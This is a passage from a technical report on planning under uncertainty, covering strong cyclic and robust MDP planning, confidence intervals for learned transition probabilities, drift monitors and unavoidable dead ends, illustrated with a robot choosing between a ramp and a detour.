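To see that strong cyclic plans qualify, take one that can visit n states before the goal. From each of these states, the plan has some path to the goal. The shortest such path visits no state twice, so it has at most n steps. Each step on it has a probability of at least e, whatever the environment picks, so the agent reaches the goal within n steps with probability at least eⁿ. If it doesn't, it is still in one of the n states, and the same bound applies to the next n steps. After k such stretches, the chance that the agent has not arrived is at most

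(1 − eⁿ)ᵏ,

which approaches zero as k grows. The expected number of stretches is at most 1/eⁿ, so the expected number of steps is at most n/eⁿ. If no step costs more than c, the worst-case expected cost is at most cn/eⁿ, which is finite.

Only strong cyclic plans qualify. Any other plan can lead to a state from which it has no path to the goal, and the agent reaches that state with probability at least eⁿ under every allowed model. The shortcut, for example, strands the robot at least 1% of the time, even at the most favourable value, q = 0.99.

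For the ramp, n is 1 and e is 0.1, so the bound on the expected number of steps is 10, which is also the exact worst case. In the yard example, the plan that takes the hill and then the steps has n = 2. If each action succeeds with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the bound is 200 and the true worst case is 110. Both figures grow quickly with n. If the robot had to make six climbs in a row, each with a success probability of at least 0.1, and every failure sent it back to the start, the worst-case expected number of climbs would be about 1.1 million. A FOND planner would accept both this plan and the single ramp.

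### The environment can pick any outcome

If the interval for every outcome is [0, 1], the environment can give any outcome a probability of 1 and so choose what happens. A robust planner then accepts only strong plans, under which every possible run reaches the goal whatever the environment chooses. Any other plan allows at least one run that loops forever or ends in a dead end, and the environment can force that run by giving each of its outcomes a probability of 1.

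Strong cyclic FOND planning therefore corresponds to a robust model whose probability intervals have positive lower bounds, however small. Strong FOND planning corresponds to a robust model with the same outcome lists but intervals of [0, 1].

### Only some lower bounds are zero

Between these extremes, the answer depends on which outcomes have a lower probability bound of zero. The table shows four versions of the ramp, assuming the robot keeps trying it.

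| Probability of reaching G | Probability of sliding back | Does the robot arrive almost surely? | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 0.9] | [0.1, 0.9] | Yes | 10 |
| [0.1, 1] | [0, 0.9] | Yes | 10 |
| [0, 0.9] | [0.1, 1] | No | Infinite |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | No | Infinite |

An interval of [0, 0.9] is harmless for sliding back, because ruling out a failure would only help the planner. If the interval is for success, the environment can set the probability to 0, which makes the ramp useless. If the probability of falling off the shortcut were in [0, 0.1], the shortcut would still be unsafe, because the environment could make the fall possible. A planner must therefore count a harmful outcome if its upper bound is above zero, but count a helpful one only if the environment can't set its probability to 0.

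Because the probabilities must add up to 1, checking each lower bound separately isn't enough. In Buffet's example of three outcomes, each with a probability in [0, 0.6], the environment can give any one outcome probability zero, but not two. If two of them are goals and the third leads back to S, repeating the action reaches a goal almost surely, with a worst-case expected cost of 1/0.4 = 2.5 if each attempt costs 1. If only one is a goal, the environment can exclude it and the plan fails. In general, the environment can exclude a group of outcomes only if each has a lower bound of zero and the upper bounds of the remaining outcomes add up to at least 1.

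With interval sets, the environment is the only decision-maker once the plan is fixed. Its best reply depends only on the current state, so it chooses one list of possible outcomes for each state. A plan reaches the goal almost surely in the worst case exactly when it is strong cyclic for every combination of lists the environment could choose. One of these combinations includes every outcome with an upper bound above zero, so a plan that meets this condition is also strong cyclic in the ordinary sense. Every strong plan meets the condition, because it still reaches the goal when some outcomes are left out. The robust planner therefore accepts every strong plan and rejects every plan that is not strong cyclic. It may accept all, some or none of the plans that are strong cyclic but not strong, depending on the intervals.

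Buffet uses this to save work. One graph contains only the transitions with a lower bound above zero, which are certainly possible, and another contains all those with an upper bound above zero, which may be possible. A simple search of each graph settles most states, and only the rest need the exact test with groups of outcomes. When every listed outcome has a positive lower bound, the two graphs are the same and the simple search settles every state.

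### One model can stand for all models with the same outcomes

If every lower bound is positive, a planner could assign any positive probabilities to the possible outcomes and still find the right set of plans. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Beyond strong-cyclic*. They treat a FOND domain as a description of infinitely many stochastic models that have the same possible outcomes but different probabilities. If a finite-memory policy reaches the goal almost surely in one of these models, it does so in all of them.

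The models in this class need not be MDPs, so the chance that the robot climbs the ramp could depend on the time of day, the weather or everything that has happened so far. The theorem also covers goals about the order of events, if the planner can express them in temporal logic.

A planner can therefore give all the outcomes of each action equal probabilities, solve the resulting MDP for the highest chance of reaching the goal, and check whether that chance is 1. With equal probabilities, the ramp and the detour each reach G with probability 1, and the shortcut reaches it with probability 0.5. The shortcut's actual probability, q, is at least 0.9, but the method still correctly finds that the shortcut can fail. Jensen, Veloso and Bowling noted in 2001 that strong cyclic plans can be found this way.

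The theorem requires three conditions, and Aminof and colleagues show that it fails without any one of them.

Finite memory is necessary because, if a policy can count without limit, whether it reaches the goal may depend on the exact probabilities. In their example, the agent repeats an action that moves it either left or right. It could finish after any move, but the policy keeps a counter that starts at 1, subtracts 1 after each move left, adds 1 after each move right, and finishes only when the counter reaches 0. If the probability of moving left is at least 0.5, the counter reaches 0 almost surely. If it is 0.4, the counter reaches 0 with probability 0.4/0.6, or about 67%, and otherwise grows without limit. The possible outcomes of each action are the same in both cases. The proof with eⁿ fails here because no single n limits the number of moves the policy may still need.

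The probabilities must also stay above some fixed positive bound in each model, which excludes the ramp that gets more polished with each slide. Finally, the list of possible outcomes must depend only on the current state and action. Otherwise, an action might lead to the goal only at the first moment in one model and only at later moments in another, so a plan that uses it immediately would succeed in the first model and fail in the second.

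The theorem lets the bound differ from model to model, so it can apply to plans that the robust calculation rules out. Suppose the robot's designers know only that p is above zero and at most 0.9, so the interval is (0, 0.9]. For every fixed p in this interval, the ramp reaches G almost surely, and the theorem applies. But the expected cost 1/p has no upper limit over the interval, so a planner that minimises worst-case cost can't use the ramp. If the environment may also lower p before each attempt, it can imitate the polished ramp, and the robot no longer arrives almost surely. Robust planners avoid this problem by requiring uncertainty sets to include their boundaries.

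### Two yes-or-no questions about the uncertainty sets

Asadi and colleagues (2025) gave an algorithm for general robust MDPs that finds every state from which the agent can reach the goal almost surely. It uses the answers to two yes-or-no questions about a state s and a set of states B, rather than using the sizes of the probabilities directly.

- **The agent's question.** Does s have an action that gives B a positive probability whichever distribution the environment picks?
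- **The environment's question.** Whichever action the agent takes in s, can the environment pick a distribution that gives B a positive probability?

The algorithm then repeats the following steps.

1. Start with the goal states and keep adding states for which the agent's question has the answer yes, with B as the set found so far. From any state left out, the environment can keep the agent away from the goal forever.
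2. If no state is left out, stop. Otherwise, start with the states left out and keep adding states for which the environment's question has the answer yes, again with B as the set found so far. The environment can bring the agent from any of these into a hopeless state with positive probability.
3. Delete all the states found in step 2, and every action that could lead to one of them. Return to step 1.

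The example is a chain of five states in which s5 is the goal. In s1, s2 and s3, the agent can take action a, which leads either to the next state in the chain or straight to s5. The estimated probabilities are 0.5 each, and the environment can choose any pair within a distance of 0.2 of them, so each probability can range from about 0.36 to 0.64. The agent can wait, which keeps it where it is, in every state except s3, and waiting is its only option in s4.

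| Round | States left | Environment can prevent arrival | States deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1, s2, s3, s4, s5 | s4 | s3, s4 |
| 2 | s1, s2, s5 | s2 | s2 |
| 3 | s1, s5 | s1 | s1 |
| 4 | s5 | none | none |

In round 1, the algorithm deletes s3 along with s4 because s3's only action may lead to s4. The agent could avoid s3 by waiting in s2, so the algorithm keeps s2 but deletes its action a, which might lead to s3. In round 2, it deletes s2 because the only action left there is waiting, which never reaches s5. The same then happens to s1, leaving only s5.

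The result is the same for any distance below about 0.707, not only for 0.2. To give s5 a probability of zero, the environment would have to move the whole 0.5 to the next state, and 0.707 is the distance between (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). Below that distance, both outcomes always have positive probabilities, so the algorithm deletes the same states in the same order.

Suppose s4 had an action that led back to s1. With any distance below 0.707, the agent could go round the chain until it reached s5, so the algorithm would keep all five states. With a distance of 0.707 or more, the environment could make the agent go round forever, and the algorithm would keep only s5.

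In the two extreme cases, the algorithm reduces to methods from FOND planning. If every listed outcome has a positive lower bound, the answer to the agent's question is yes when some action has at least one outcome in B, and the algorithm does the same work as the pruning that finds strong cyclic plans. If the environment can pick any outcome, the answer is yes only when some action has all its outcomes in B, since the environment would otherwise pick one outside B. Step 1 is then the backward computation for strong plans, and one round of deletions is enough.

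Asadi and colleagues prove the algorithm correct with the same argument as above. From any state that remains when the algorithm finishes, the agent can reach the goal within a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed positive probability, so it almost surely reaches the goal eventually. They also extend the algorithm to tasks without an end point, such as alternating forever between two places that supply different resources.

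The modeller still has to define the uncertainty sets carefully. Many researchers include every distribution within a given distance of an estimate. Unless the modeller also excludes outcomes that the estimate rules out, the environment can give a small probability to any state, however small the allowed distance. The detour could then end in D, and the robot would have no plan that reaches G almost surely. Asadi and colleagues note that other researchers avoid this by forbidding the environment to add new outcomes.

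### Below probability 1 the numbers matter

The list of possible outcomes tells a planner whether a plan succeeds with probability 0, with probability 1 or with some probability in between. It can't rank the plans in between. In an example of Aminof and colleagues, one action reaches the goal with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.1, and both otherwise lead to a dead end. A second model swaps the two probabilities. Both models have the same outcomes, but no plan is best in both. (Such cases led them to define best-effort policies, which a later section covers.)

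To compare such plans, a robust planner computes each state's value, its best worst-case probability of success. Material from the PRISM project gives the calculation as a form of robust value iteration. The planner first finds the states with value 1 and value 0 by searching the graph. It starts the others at 0 and repeatedly applies

x(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) x(s′).

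On the original five-state chain, the worst distribution gives s5 a probability of 0.36 and the next state 0.64. The value of s4 is 0, so the values of s3, s2 and s1 are 0.36, 0.59 and 0.74. The value of s1 would rise to 0.81 with a distance of 0.1 instead of 0.2, and to 0.875 with exact probabilities of 0.5. The test for probability 1 has the same result in all three cases.

When the plan can loop, value iteration only approaches the true values. In August 2026, Asadi and colleagues published an algorithm that finds them exactly for uncertainty sets defined by linear inequalities. These include intervals and sets limited by several kinds of distance from an estimate. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary plan, computes its worst-case probabilities and looks for ways to improve the plan.

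To evaluate a fixed plan, the algorithm first identifies the states with probability 0 or 1 using the 2025 method. For the rest, it solves a linear program that treats probability as a flow, with one unit entering at the starting state. The variables that track this flow are the expected number of visits to each state and the expected number of times the agent takes each transition. They must satisfy four conditions.

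- No number is negative.
- The visits to a state equal the flow that enters it, plus the initial unit if it is the starting state.
- The flow that leaves a state equals the number of visits to it.
- The flow leaves each state in proportions that the uncertainty set allows.

The worst case is the flow that brings the least to the goal. In the last condition, the proportions are ratios of two unknowns, which a linear program can't handle. Multiplying the inequality by the number of visits removes the ratio. For s1 in the chain, the flow from s1 to s5 must then be between 0.36 and 0.64 times the number of visits to s1.

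If the agent starts in s1 and always takes action a, the environment sends 0.36 of the unit to s5 and 0.64 to s2. From s2, 0.23 goes to s5 and 0.41 to s3, and from s3, 0.15 goes to s5 and 0.26 to s4. In total, 0.74 reaches s5, the same as the value above.

The algorithm then tries to improve the plan in two ways. It first computes the worst-case value of taking each action once in each state and following the current plan afterwards. If this value is better than the current one in any state, the agent switches to the better action there.

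For some tasks, this step can miss an improvement. Suppose the robot only has to avoid falling into D, and at S it can either take the shortcut or wait. If the current plan is to take the shortcut, S has a value of 0.9. Waiting once first gives the same value, so the step finds nothing better, but waiting forever avoids D with certainty. The algorithm therefore groups states with equal values and applies the test for probability 1 within each group, using only the actions that don't lower the value. Here it finds that the robot can stay at S forever, which raises the value to 1.

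Each change makes the plan better in at least one state and worse in none. Only finitely many plans assign one action to each state, so the algorithm must stop, and Asadi and colleagues prove that the last plan is optimal. The algorithm gives the exact worst-case probability for every state, so a planner can check any threshold λ directly.

### Sets of outcomes with known probabilities

Some problems mix outcomes whose odds are known with outcomes whose odds are not. In their 2007 paper, Trevizan and colleagues introduced a model for such problems, the MDP with set-valued transitions. An action leads to a set of states with a known probability, and the environment then picks a state within that set. Shirota Filho and Cozman, in *Markov Decision Processes with Set-Valued Transitions*, restate its Bellman equation for discounted rewards. With costs instead, it becomes

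J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ m(k | s, a) max over s′ in k of J(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible sets k and m(k | s, a) is the probability of each. If every set contains a single state, the maximum has nothing to choose from and the model is an ordinary MDP. If each action has one set with probability 1, the sum disappears and the model is a FOND problem in which the environment picks the outcome.

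All the versions of the ramp fit this model. The table gives the probability of each set.

| Interval for p | {G} | {S} | {G, S} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| [0.1, 0.9] | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| [0.1, 1] | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| [0, 0.9] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| [0, 1] | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For [0.1, 0.9], the robot succeeds with probability 0.1, slides back with probability 0.1, and the environment chooses the outcome with the remaining probability of 0.8. The environment always chooses S, so the ramp's cost satisfies J(S) = 1 + 0.1 J(S) + 0.8 J(S), which gives 10 as before.

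In the algorithm for probability 1, the agent checks whether an action gives B a positive probability in every case. Here, that is true exactly when at least one of the action's sets lies entirely inside B. If all the sets are single states, at least one outcome must be in B, as in the strong cyclic computation. If there is only one set, all its outcomes must be in B, as in the computation for strong plans.

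Set-valued transitions can't represent every robust MDP. One example is the earlier action with three outcomes, each with a probability in [0, 0.6]. No set with positive probability can contain just one state, because that state would then have a lower bound above zero. Each state has an upper bound of 0.6, so the sets that leave it out must have a total probability of 0.4. The only such set is the pair of the other two states, so each of the three pairs would need a probability of 0.4. That adds up to 1.2, but the total can't exceed 1.

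The model is less general but simplifies the calculation, because the planner only has to find the worst state in each set, whereas a general uncertainty set requires a search for the worst distribution. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, give this simplicity as a reason to use the model for robots that face both kinds of uncertainty, such as motor errors with known rates and people whose behaviour is hard to predict.

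Their example is a robot on a map of hexagonal cells. The robot knows which cell it is in but not its exact position there. When it moves forward, the action works as intended with probability 0.8 and takes the robot to one of two neighbouring cells, depending on its exact position. The robot drifts into each of two other cells with probability 0.1. Suppose the costs to go from the two intended cells are 10 and 6, and from the other two 8 and 12. The worst-case expected cost after the move is 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 12 = 10. A planner that used an ordinary MDP would have to make up probabilities for the two intended cells.

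*The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (2024) uses the same model for an agent that sometimes takes a different action from the one it chose. The probability of such a slip is known, but the outcomes of the actions have no probabilities. *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (2026) applies the model to robots.

Shirota Filho and Cozman discuss a 1987 economics study in which John Rust modelled how Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at a bus company in Madison, decided when to replace engines. Rust needed probabilities for how a bus's mileage would grow from month to month and tried eight families of distributions. The data ruled out none of them, but an ordinary MDP required a single choice, so Rust selected one partly because it was simple. Shirota Filho and Cozman argue that set-valued transitions would have made that choice unnecessary.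 Such transitions would also allow for influences missing from the company's records, such as aggressive driving or poor fuel, because an action could lead to the set of all engine conditions consistent with the recorded mileage.

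## What must be known beforehand, and what if it is wrong?

This report has so far taken the intervals and the lists of outcomes as given, but modellers get them from trials, expert judgement or learning programs, any of which can be wrong. A robust plan's guarantee holds if the uncertainty sets contain the true probabilities, and a qualitative plan's holds if the list for each action includes everything the action can do.

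An error in the probabilities does a different kind of harm from an error in the list of possible outcomes. Suppose tests put the ramp's success probability p in [0.3, 0.9], and the robust planner chooses the ramp because its worst-case expected cost is 3.3, below the detour's 4. If the true p is 0.2, the ramp's expected cost is 5, but the robot still reaches G almost surely. If the ramp can also drop the robot somewhere the model omits, the robot may never reach G.

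### From counts to intervals

To estimate a probability, a modeller tries the action n times in the same state and counts how often the outcome occurs. If it occurs k times, the estimate is k/n. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, then gives an interval that extends on either side of the estimate by

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where δ is the accepted chance of error, 0.05 for 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method. If many teams each ran their own n trials, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true probability.

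Six successes in twelve attempts on the ramp give a half-width of 0.39 and the interval [0.11, 0.89], almost the same as the one the robot's designers started with. If half of the further attempts also succeed, the lower end passes 0.25 at about the 30th attempt, and above 0.25 the ramp is better than the detour.

The Clopper–Pearson interval makes better use of the same data. It keeps every value of p for which a count at least as high as the observed one, and a count at least as low, each have probability at least δ/2. For six successes in twelve attempts it gives [0.21, 0.79], and at the same success rate 18 attempts are enough to raise the lower end above 0.25. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compare such methods in *What Are the Odds?* and recommend Clopper–Pearson or a corrected version of Wilson's interval over Hoeffding. They also warn that several textbook formulas, including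 the one based on the normal curve, can fall short of their stated confidence when samples are few.

### One interval or all of them

A plan depends on many probabilities. The mountain-car model of Buffet and Aberdeen has 32 × 32 = 1,024 states, and the car can drive forwards, drive backwards or coast. If each of the 3,072 pairs of state and action has three possible outcomes, the model contains 9,216 probability intervals. At 95% confidence for each interval, about 460 may not contain the true probability, and there is practically no chance that all of them do.

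The usual remedy is the union bound, by which the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. To be 95% sure that all 9,216 intervals are right, the modeller therefore allows each one an error probability of 0.05/9,216.

| What the 95% confidence covers | Error allowed per interval | Hoeffding half-width with 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| One interval | 0.05 | 0.043 |
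| All 9,216 intervals | 0.0000054 | 0.080 |
| Every pair of cells under every action, 3.1 million in all | 0.000000016 | 0.097 |

Each interval becomes almost twice as wide. To get back to a half-width of 0.043, the modeller would need about 3,500 samples for each state and action instead of 1,000. The increase is modest because the half-width depends on the number of intervals only through its logarithm. The last row applies when nobody knows in advance which cells an action can lead to. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes this standard method, which divides the permitted error among all combinations of state, action and next state.

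A plan built on the narrower intervals may still do better than its worst-case figure, since the true probabilities are unlikely to be at their worst everywhere else. But nobody can then say how confident to be in that figure.

Modellers can save samples by using what they know about the problem. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that an action with two outcomes needs only one interval, because the two probabilities add up to 1, and an action with one outcome needs none. If only the probability of reaching the goal matters, the modeller can also ignore probabilities that can't affect it. For example, the robot can reach G with certainty by the detour, so the value of S is 1 whatever p is, and the modeller needs no ramp trials to show this. With better intervals and shortcuts of this kind, Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 100.

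Modellers can also combine data from different places. On the two windy ramps, suppose trials on the first put its success probability w in [0.3, 0.6] and trials on the second put 1 − w in [0.5, 0.8], which means w is in [0.2, 0.5]. Combining the two results narrows w to [0.3, 0.5]. The worst-case cost of climbing both ramps is then 4.8, compared with 5.3 if the planner treats the two intervals separately. Schnitzer and colleagues do this for models with many shared quantities. In their example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels, so every position on the map provides evidence about the same two channels. Because the linked set isn't rectangular, they enclose it in larger sets that are easier to handle. In their tests, the resulting guarantee was still substantially tighter than with separate intervals.

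*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) uses another kind of structure, in which a state consists of several variables, such as position and battery charge, and each changes in a way that depends on only a few others. The learner can then estimate each variable's changes separately, which requires far fewer probabilities than a table of complete states.

### Looking at the data more than once

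Modellers often collect some samples, compute the intervals, and collect more if the result isn't precise enough. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues show in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that this can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the ramp's true p is 0.2 and the designers check a 95% interval after every ten attempts, intending to stop as soon as its lower end exceeds 0.25. They will stop only if an interval is wrong, and each additional check makes it more likely that one will be.

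The paper proves that the problem affects all the common intervals. The largest fluctuations in the sample average shrink slightly more slowly than the intervals do, so for suitable error levels, someone who kept checking forever would, with probability 1, see an interval miss the true value. The paper also identifies the mistake in the correctness proofs of most earlier work on the subject. However, existing programs that use Hoeffding's inequality could not be made to fail reliably, because its intervals are so wide.

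Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, are all correct, however many samples arrive and whenever the modeller stops. Each interval is a little wider than one for a single check, but the planner can update its estimates after every sample and direct the next trials to the actions that currently look best. On a set of standard problems, this method needed on average about 50 times fewer samples than the earlier method that handled repeated checks correctly.

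*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways of learning probabilities while an agent acts: a single best estimate, intervals with a stated confidence, and intervals that shift step by step as data arrive. All three approach the true probabilities if the agent tries every action often enough, but only the intervals with a stated confidence provide a guarantee after a finite number of trials.

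### The problem of zero

A single observation proves that an outcome is possible, but samples can't prove that an outcome is impossible. If an outcome never occurs in 1,000 attempts, its probability could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, because an outcome with that probability has a 5% chance of not occurring in 1,000 attempts. For the limit to hold for all 9,216 transitions of the mountain car at once, with the same confidence, it has to rise to about 1.2%.

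The interval for an outcome that never occurred therefore runs from zero to something above zero. As the previous section showed, such an interval can change whether a plan reaches the goal almost surely. Suppose the designers try the ramp 1,000 times and see 500 successes, 500 slides and no falls. If they put a fall into D on the list of outcomes, with a probability in [0, 0.003], the ramp no longer leads to G almost surely. A million attempts without a fall would reduce the upper end to 0.000003, but that would not restore the guarantee. If they leave the fall off the list, the ramp does lead to G almost surely. No number of attempts without a fall can settle whether it belongs on the list, so the designers have to decide from what they know about ramps.

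It can also be hard to tell whether an outcome that would help the agent is possible. If the robot has slid back in all of 1,000 attempts, p may be 0.001, and the robot will arrive almost surely, or p may be 0, and it never will. Kueffner and colleagues use this kind of example to show why learning from samples alone can't work in general when an agent may take unlimited time. Without further assumptions, no finite set of samples can rule out an unseen transition, and that transition may change the probability of success from 0 to 1.

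A modeller can add one of two assumptions. The first is that the list of possible outcomes is known and only their probabilities are not. The second is that every possible outcome has at least a known minimum probability, p_min. Under the second assumption, the modeller computes a lower bound on the probability of each outcome seen so far and waits until these bounds add up to at least 1 − p_min, which leaves no room for another outcome. The calculation is more direct for the ramp, because its list {G, S} exists before the trials start. If any other outcome must have a probability of at least 1%, then 299 attempts that all end in G or S give 95% confidence that the list is complete.

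The choice of interval matters here too. If an outcome occurred 10 times in 1,000 attempts, Hoeffding's interval is [0, 0.053], which includes zero although the outcome is possible. The Clopper–Pearson interval is [0.005, 0.018]. Schnitzer and colleagues note that if the list of possible outcomes is known, a tiny positive number can replace a lower bound of zero. The planner can then use the ramp after 1,000 failures, but the worst-case cost depends on a number that the modeller made up, so a minimum of one in a million gives a worst-case cost of a million.

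### A fall that nobody listed

Suppose that each attempt on the ramp has a 1% chance of dropping the robot into D, and that the model omits this. The FOND planner still sees the list {G, S} and accepts the ramp as a strong cyclic plan. In reality, each attempt ends in G with probability p, in D with probability f = 0.01, and otherwise back at S. Since the robot repeats the attempt until it reaches either G or D, it reaches G with probability

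p / (p + f).

| True p | Ramp, f = 0.1% | Ramp, f = 1% | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.997 | 0.968 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 1 |

The strong cyclic plan was supposed to be certain to succeed, but it succeeds 91% of the time at p = 0.1 and 98% at p = 0.5. The loss is larger on a poor ramp because the robot takes the risk again at every attempt. At p = 0.1 it makes about nine attempts on average, each with a 1% risk, which adds up to about 9%. The plan works by retrying, and retrying also increases the total risk from any danger that the list leaves out.

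Robust planning does not protect against this error by itself. With p in [0.3, 0.9] and a set that contains only G and S, the robust planner chooses the ramp and guarantees a worst-case cost of 3.3 and almost sure arrival. If the unlisted fall exists, the robot is lost in up to 3.2% of its journeys and the expected cost is infinite, even if the interval for p is correct. If the set had given D a probability in [0, 0.01], the ramp's worst-case cost would have been infinite, and the planner would have chosen the detour.

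The detour is unaffected because the robot never touches the ramp. Its guarantee still depends on its own list of outcomes being complete, and 1,000 successful trips would show only that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. But a strong plan never returns to a state, so it takes each unlisted risk at most once per journey. A hidden 1% risk on the detour would make 1% of journeys fail, while the same risk on each try at a ramp with p = 0.1 would make 9% fail.

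When a modeller defines an uncertainty set by distance from an estimate, the choice of distance can determine whether the set includes outcomes to which the estimate gives zero probability. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) compares four common choices. Total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities) and the Wasserstein distance (how much probability has to move, and how far) allow such outcomes, while the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences don't.

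*Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) presents a robust planner that searches a tree of simulated futures. It uses total variation to define the set of models it plans against, but states with an estimated probability of zero must stay at zero. In its tests with a wrong slip probability, the researchers made the set large enough to contain the true model. The tests therefore show how well the planner copes with errors that the set covers, not whether a modeller would choose the right set. In *Robust Online Planning with Imperfect Models*, Rostov and Kaisers state the corresponding limit for their planner, which seeks the best worst-case performance within a chosen bound on the model's error.

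Letting the probabilities differ from the estimates by a total variation of up to 0.01 would cover the unlisted fall, but it would also let the detour end in D. With an estimate of p = 0.5, the worst-case probability of success is then 0.99 for the detour and 0.98 for the ramp.

### Learning what an action can do

A program can learn action models from records of earlier journeys, so that people don't have to write them by hand. For actions with a single, predictable result, *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) defines this learning as *safe* if any plan that works in the learned model also works under the real, unknown one. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard notation for preconditions and effects.

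For uncertain actions, *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) gives an algorithm that learns an interval for each probability, so that with high probability the intervals contain the true environment. That model treats the effects on different facts as independent. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) removes this restriction. In its model, each action has a small number of possible outcomes, and each outcome may change any number of facts together, as a FOND effect does. The algorithm learns only from existing records and permits an action only in states where the learned model is accurate. If the records show the ramp only in dry weather, such a model should not let the robot climb it in the rain.

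Such caution can leave the robot with no allowed actions. Deng and Juba therefore also guarantee that the model is approximately complete, meaning that if the recorded journeys reach goals of a certain kind, then with high probability the learned model contains plans that reach goals of the same kind. The number of records needed stays manageable as long as actions have few possible outcomes.

A model can also be wrong because it leaves out a condition. Suppose the ramp always works when dry and never when wet, but the model has no atom for wetness. In the records, the ramp seems to succeed at random, so the list {G, S} looks right and a strong cyclic planner accepts it. On a wet day, the robot then retries the ramp all day. Both listed outcomes are real, but the fairness assumption is false. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*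 (2026) describes a learner that looks for such conditions. It adds hypotheses as it goes, chooses trials based on its remaining uncertainty, and tolerates noisy observations.

Language models can write action models from a description in ordinary words, without any records. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty of them and found that some could fill in missing actions. Finding the mistakes afterwards is harder. In a preliminary experiment for *Text2World* (2025), a language model judged whether generated planning models contained errors of meaning, such as a missing precondition or contradictory effects. Its accuracy was 55%, which is close to guessing. It caught 45% of the faulty models, and when it reported an error, it was right 56% of the time. These figures date from early 2025, and language models have improved greatly since.

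Recent systems add checks to the language model's own judgement. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) describes one that first checks each generated action for errors of syntax and meaning and sends it back for correction. It then gives the complete domain model to several classical planners with a test problem, and uses the results to find missing facts or effects. This works well for omissions that make the problem unsolvable, for example if nothing in the model ever puts the robot at G. But forgetting a bad outcome can make a plan easier to find. If the model leaves out the fall, the ramp looks better, and a successful test doesn't reveal the omission.

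### What the robot can notice on the way

Some errors show up only when the robot acts. The simplest check is to compare each new state with the list of possible outcomes. If the robot tries the ramp and ends up anywhere other than G or S, that single observation proves the list wrong. This is the only possible check for a FOND model, because its list has no frequencies.

Intervals allow a further check, since some records are very unlikely under every probability in the set. A monitor could start with an evidence score of 1, multiply it by 1/0.9 after each slide, and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. The factor is 1/0.9 because the robot slides back at most 90% of the time on any permitted ramp, where p is at least 0.1. If p is in that range, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the robot keeps trying. On a ramp that has become impassable, the alarm comes at the 29th slide,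 and the robot can still take the detour. One success ends the test, since it proves that the ramp is passable.

Smaller errors take much longer to detect. If p has dropped to 0.05, a similar test with factors suited to that value needs about 180 attempts on average. The robot reaches G after about 20, so the monitor would need to combine the records of about nine journeys.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) treats the general problem this way, as a statistical test that may raise an alarm at any time. It also explains why the monitor should compare the records with a set of models. A single learned model is almost certainly a little wrong, so an alarm would be justified from the start and would carry no information. If the designers entered p = 0.5 and the truth were 0.503, the monitor would eventually raise an alarm over a difference that doesn't matter. With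 the interval [0.1, 0.9], it raises an alarm only when the guarantee may no longer hold. According to *Alignment Monitoring* (2025), earlier methods for comparing a model with reality during operation dealt with deterministic systems, where one contradiction proves the model wrong.

A monitor can also work without a model of the probabilities. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) compares the sequences of states from recent journeys with those from earlier ones by measuring how much one sequence would have to change to become the other. If the ramp had become more slippery, the recent sequences would contain longer runs of S.

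These monitors can detect an unlisted fall only when it happens, and by then the robot is in D. With a 1% chance of falling per attempt, the first fall comes after about 100 attempts on average, or about 51 journeys at p = 0.5. After a fall, only other robots that receive the report can still switch to the detour.

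## What can a planner do when no plan is sure to succeed?

Suppose the ramp and the detour are closed, so that the robot at S has only the shortcut. The shortcut takes the robot to G with a probability q between 0.9 and 0.99 and otherwise drops it into D. A strong planner reports that no plan exists, because its set of safe states never grows beyond G. A strong cyclic planner removes D, then S, and reports the same. A robust planner computes an infinite expected cost. The only useful figure left is the worst-case probability of success, 0.9.

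*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) distinguishes dead ends that some plan avoids from those that no plan can rule out. If the ramp or the detour is open, D is avoidable, and some SSP methods still work with small changes. The estimated cost of D keeps rising until the planner no longer picks actions that may lead there. If only the shortcut is open, D is unavoidable. Every plan then has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't rank them.

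*Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) describes unavoidable dead ends as common, especially when a budget is limited or the agent can run out of options. In a simulated attack on a computer network, for example, the attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed exploit, so each attempt leaves fewer exploits to try.

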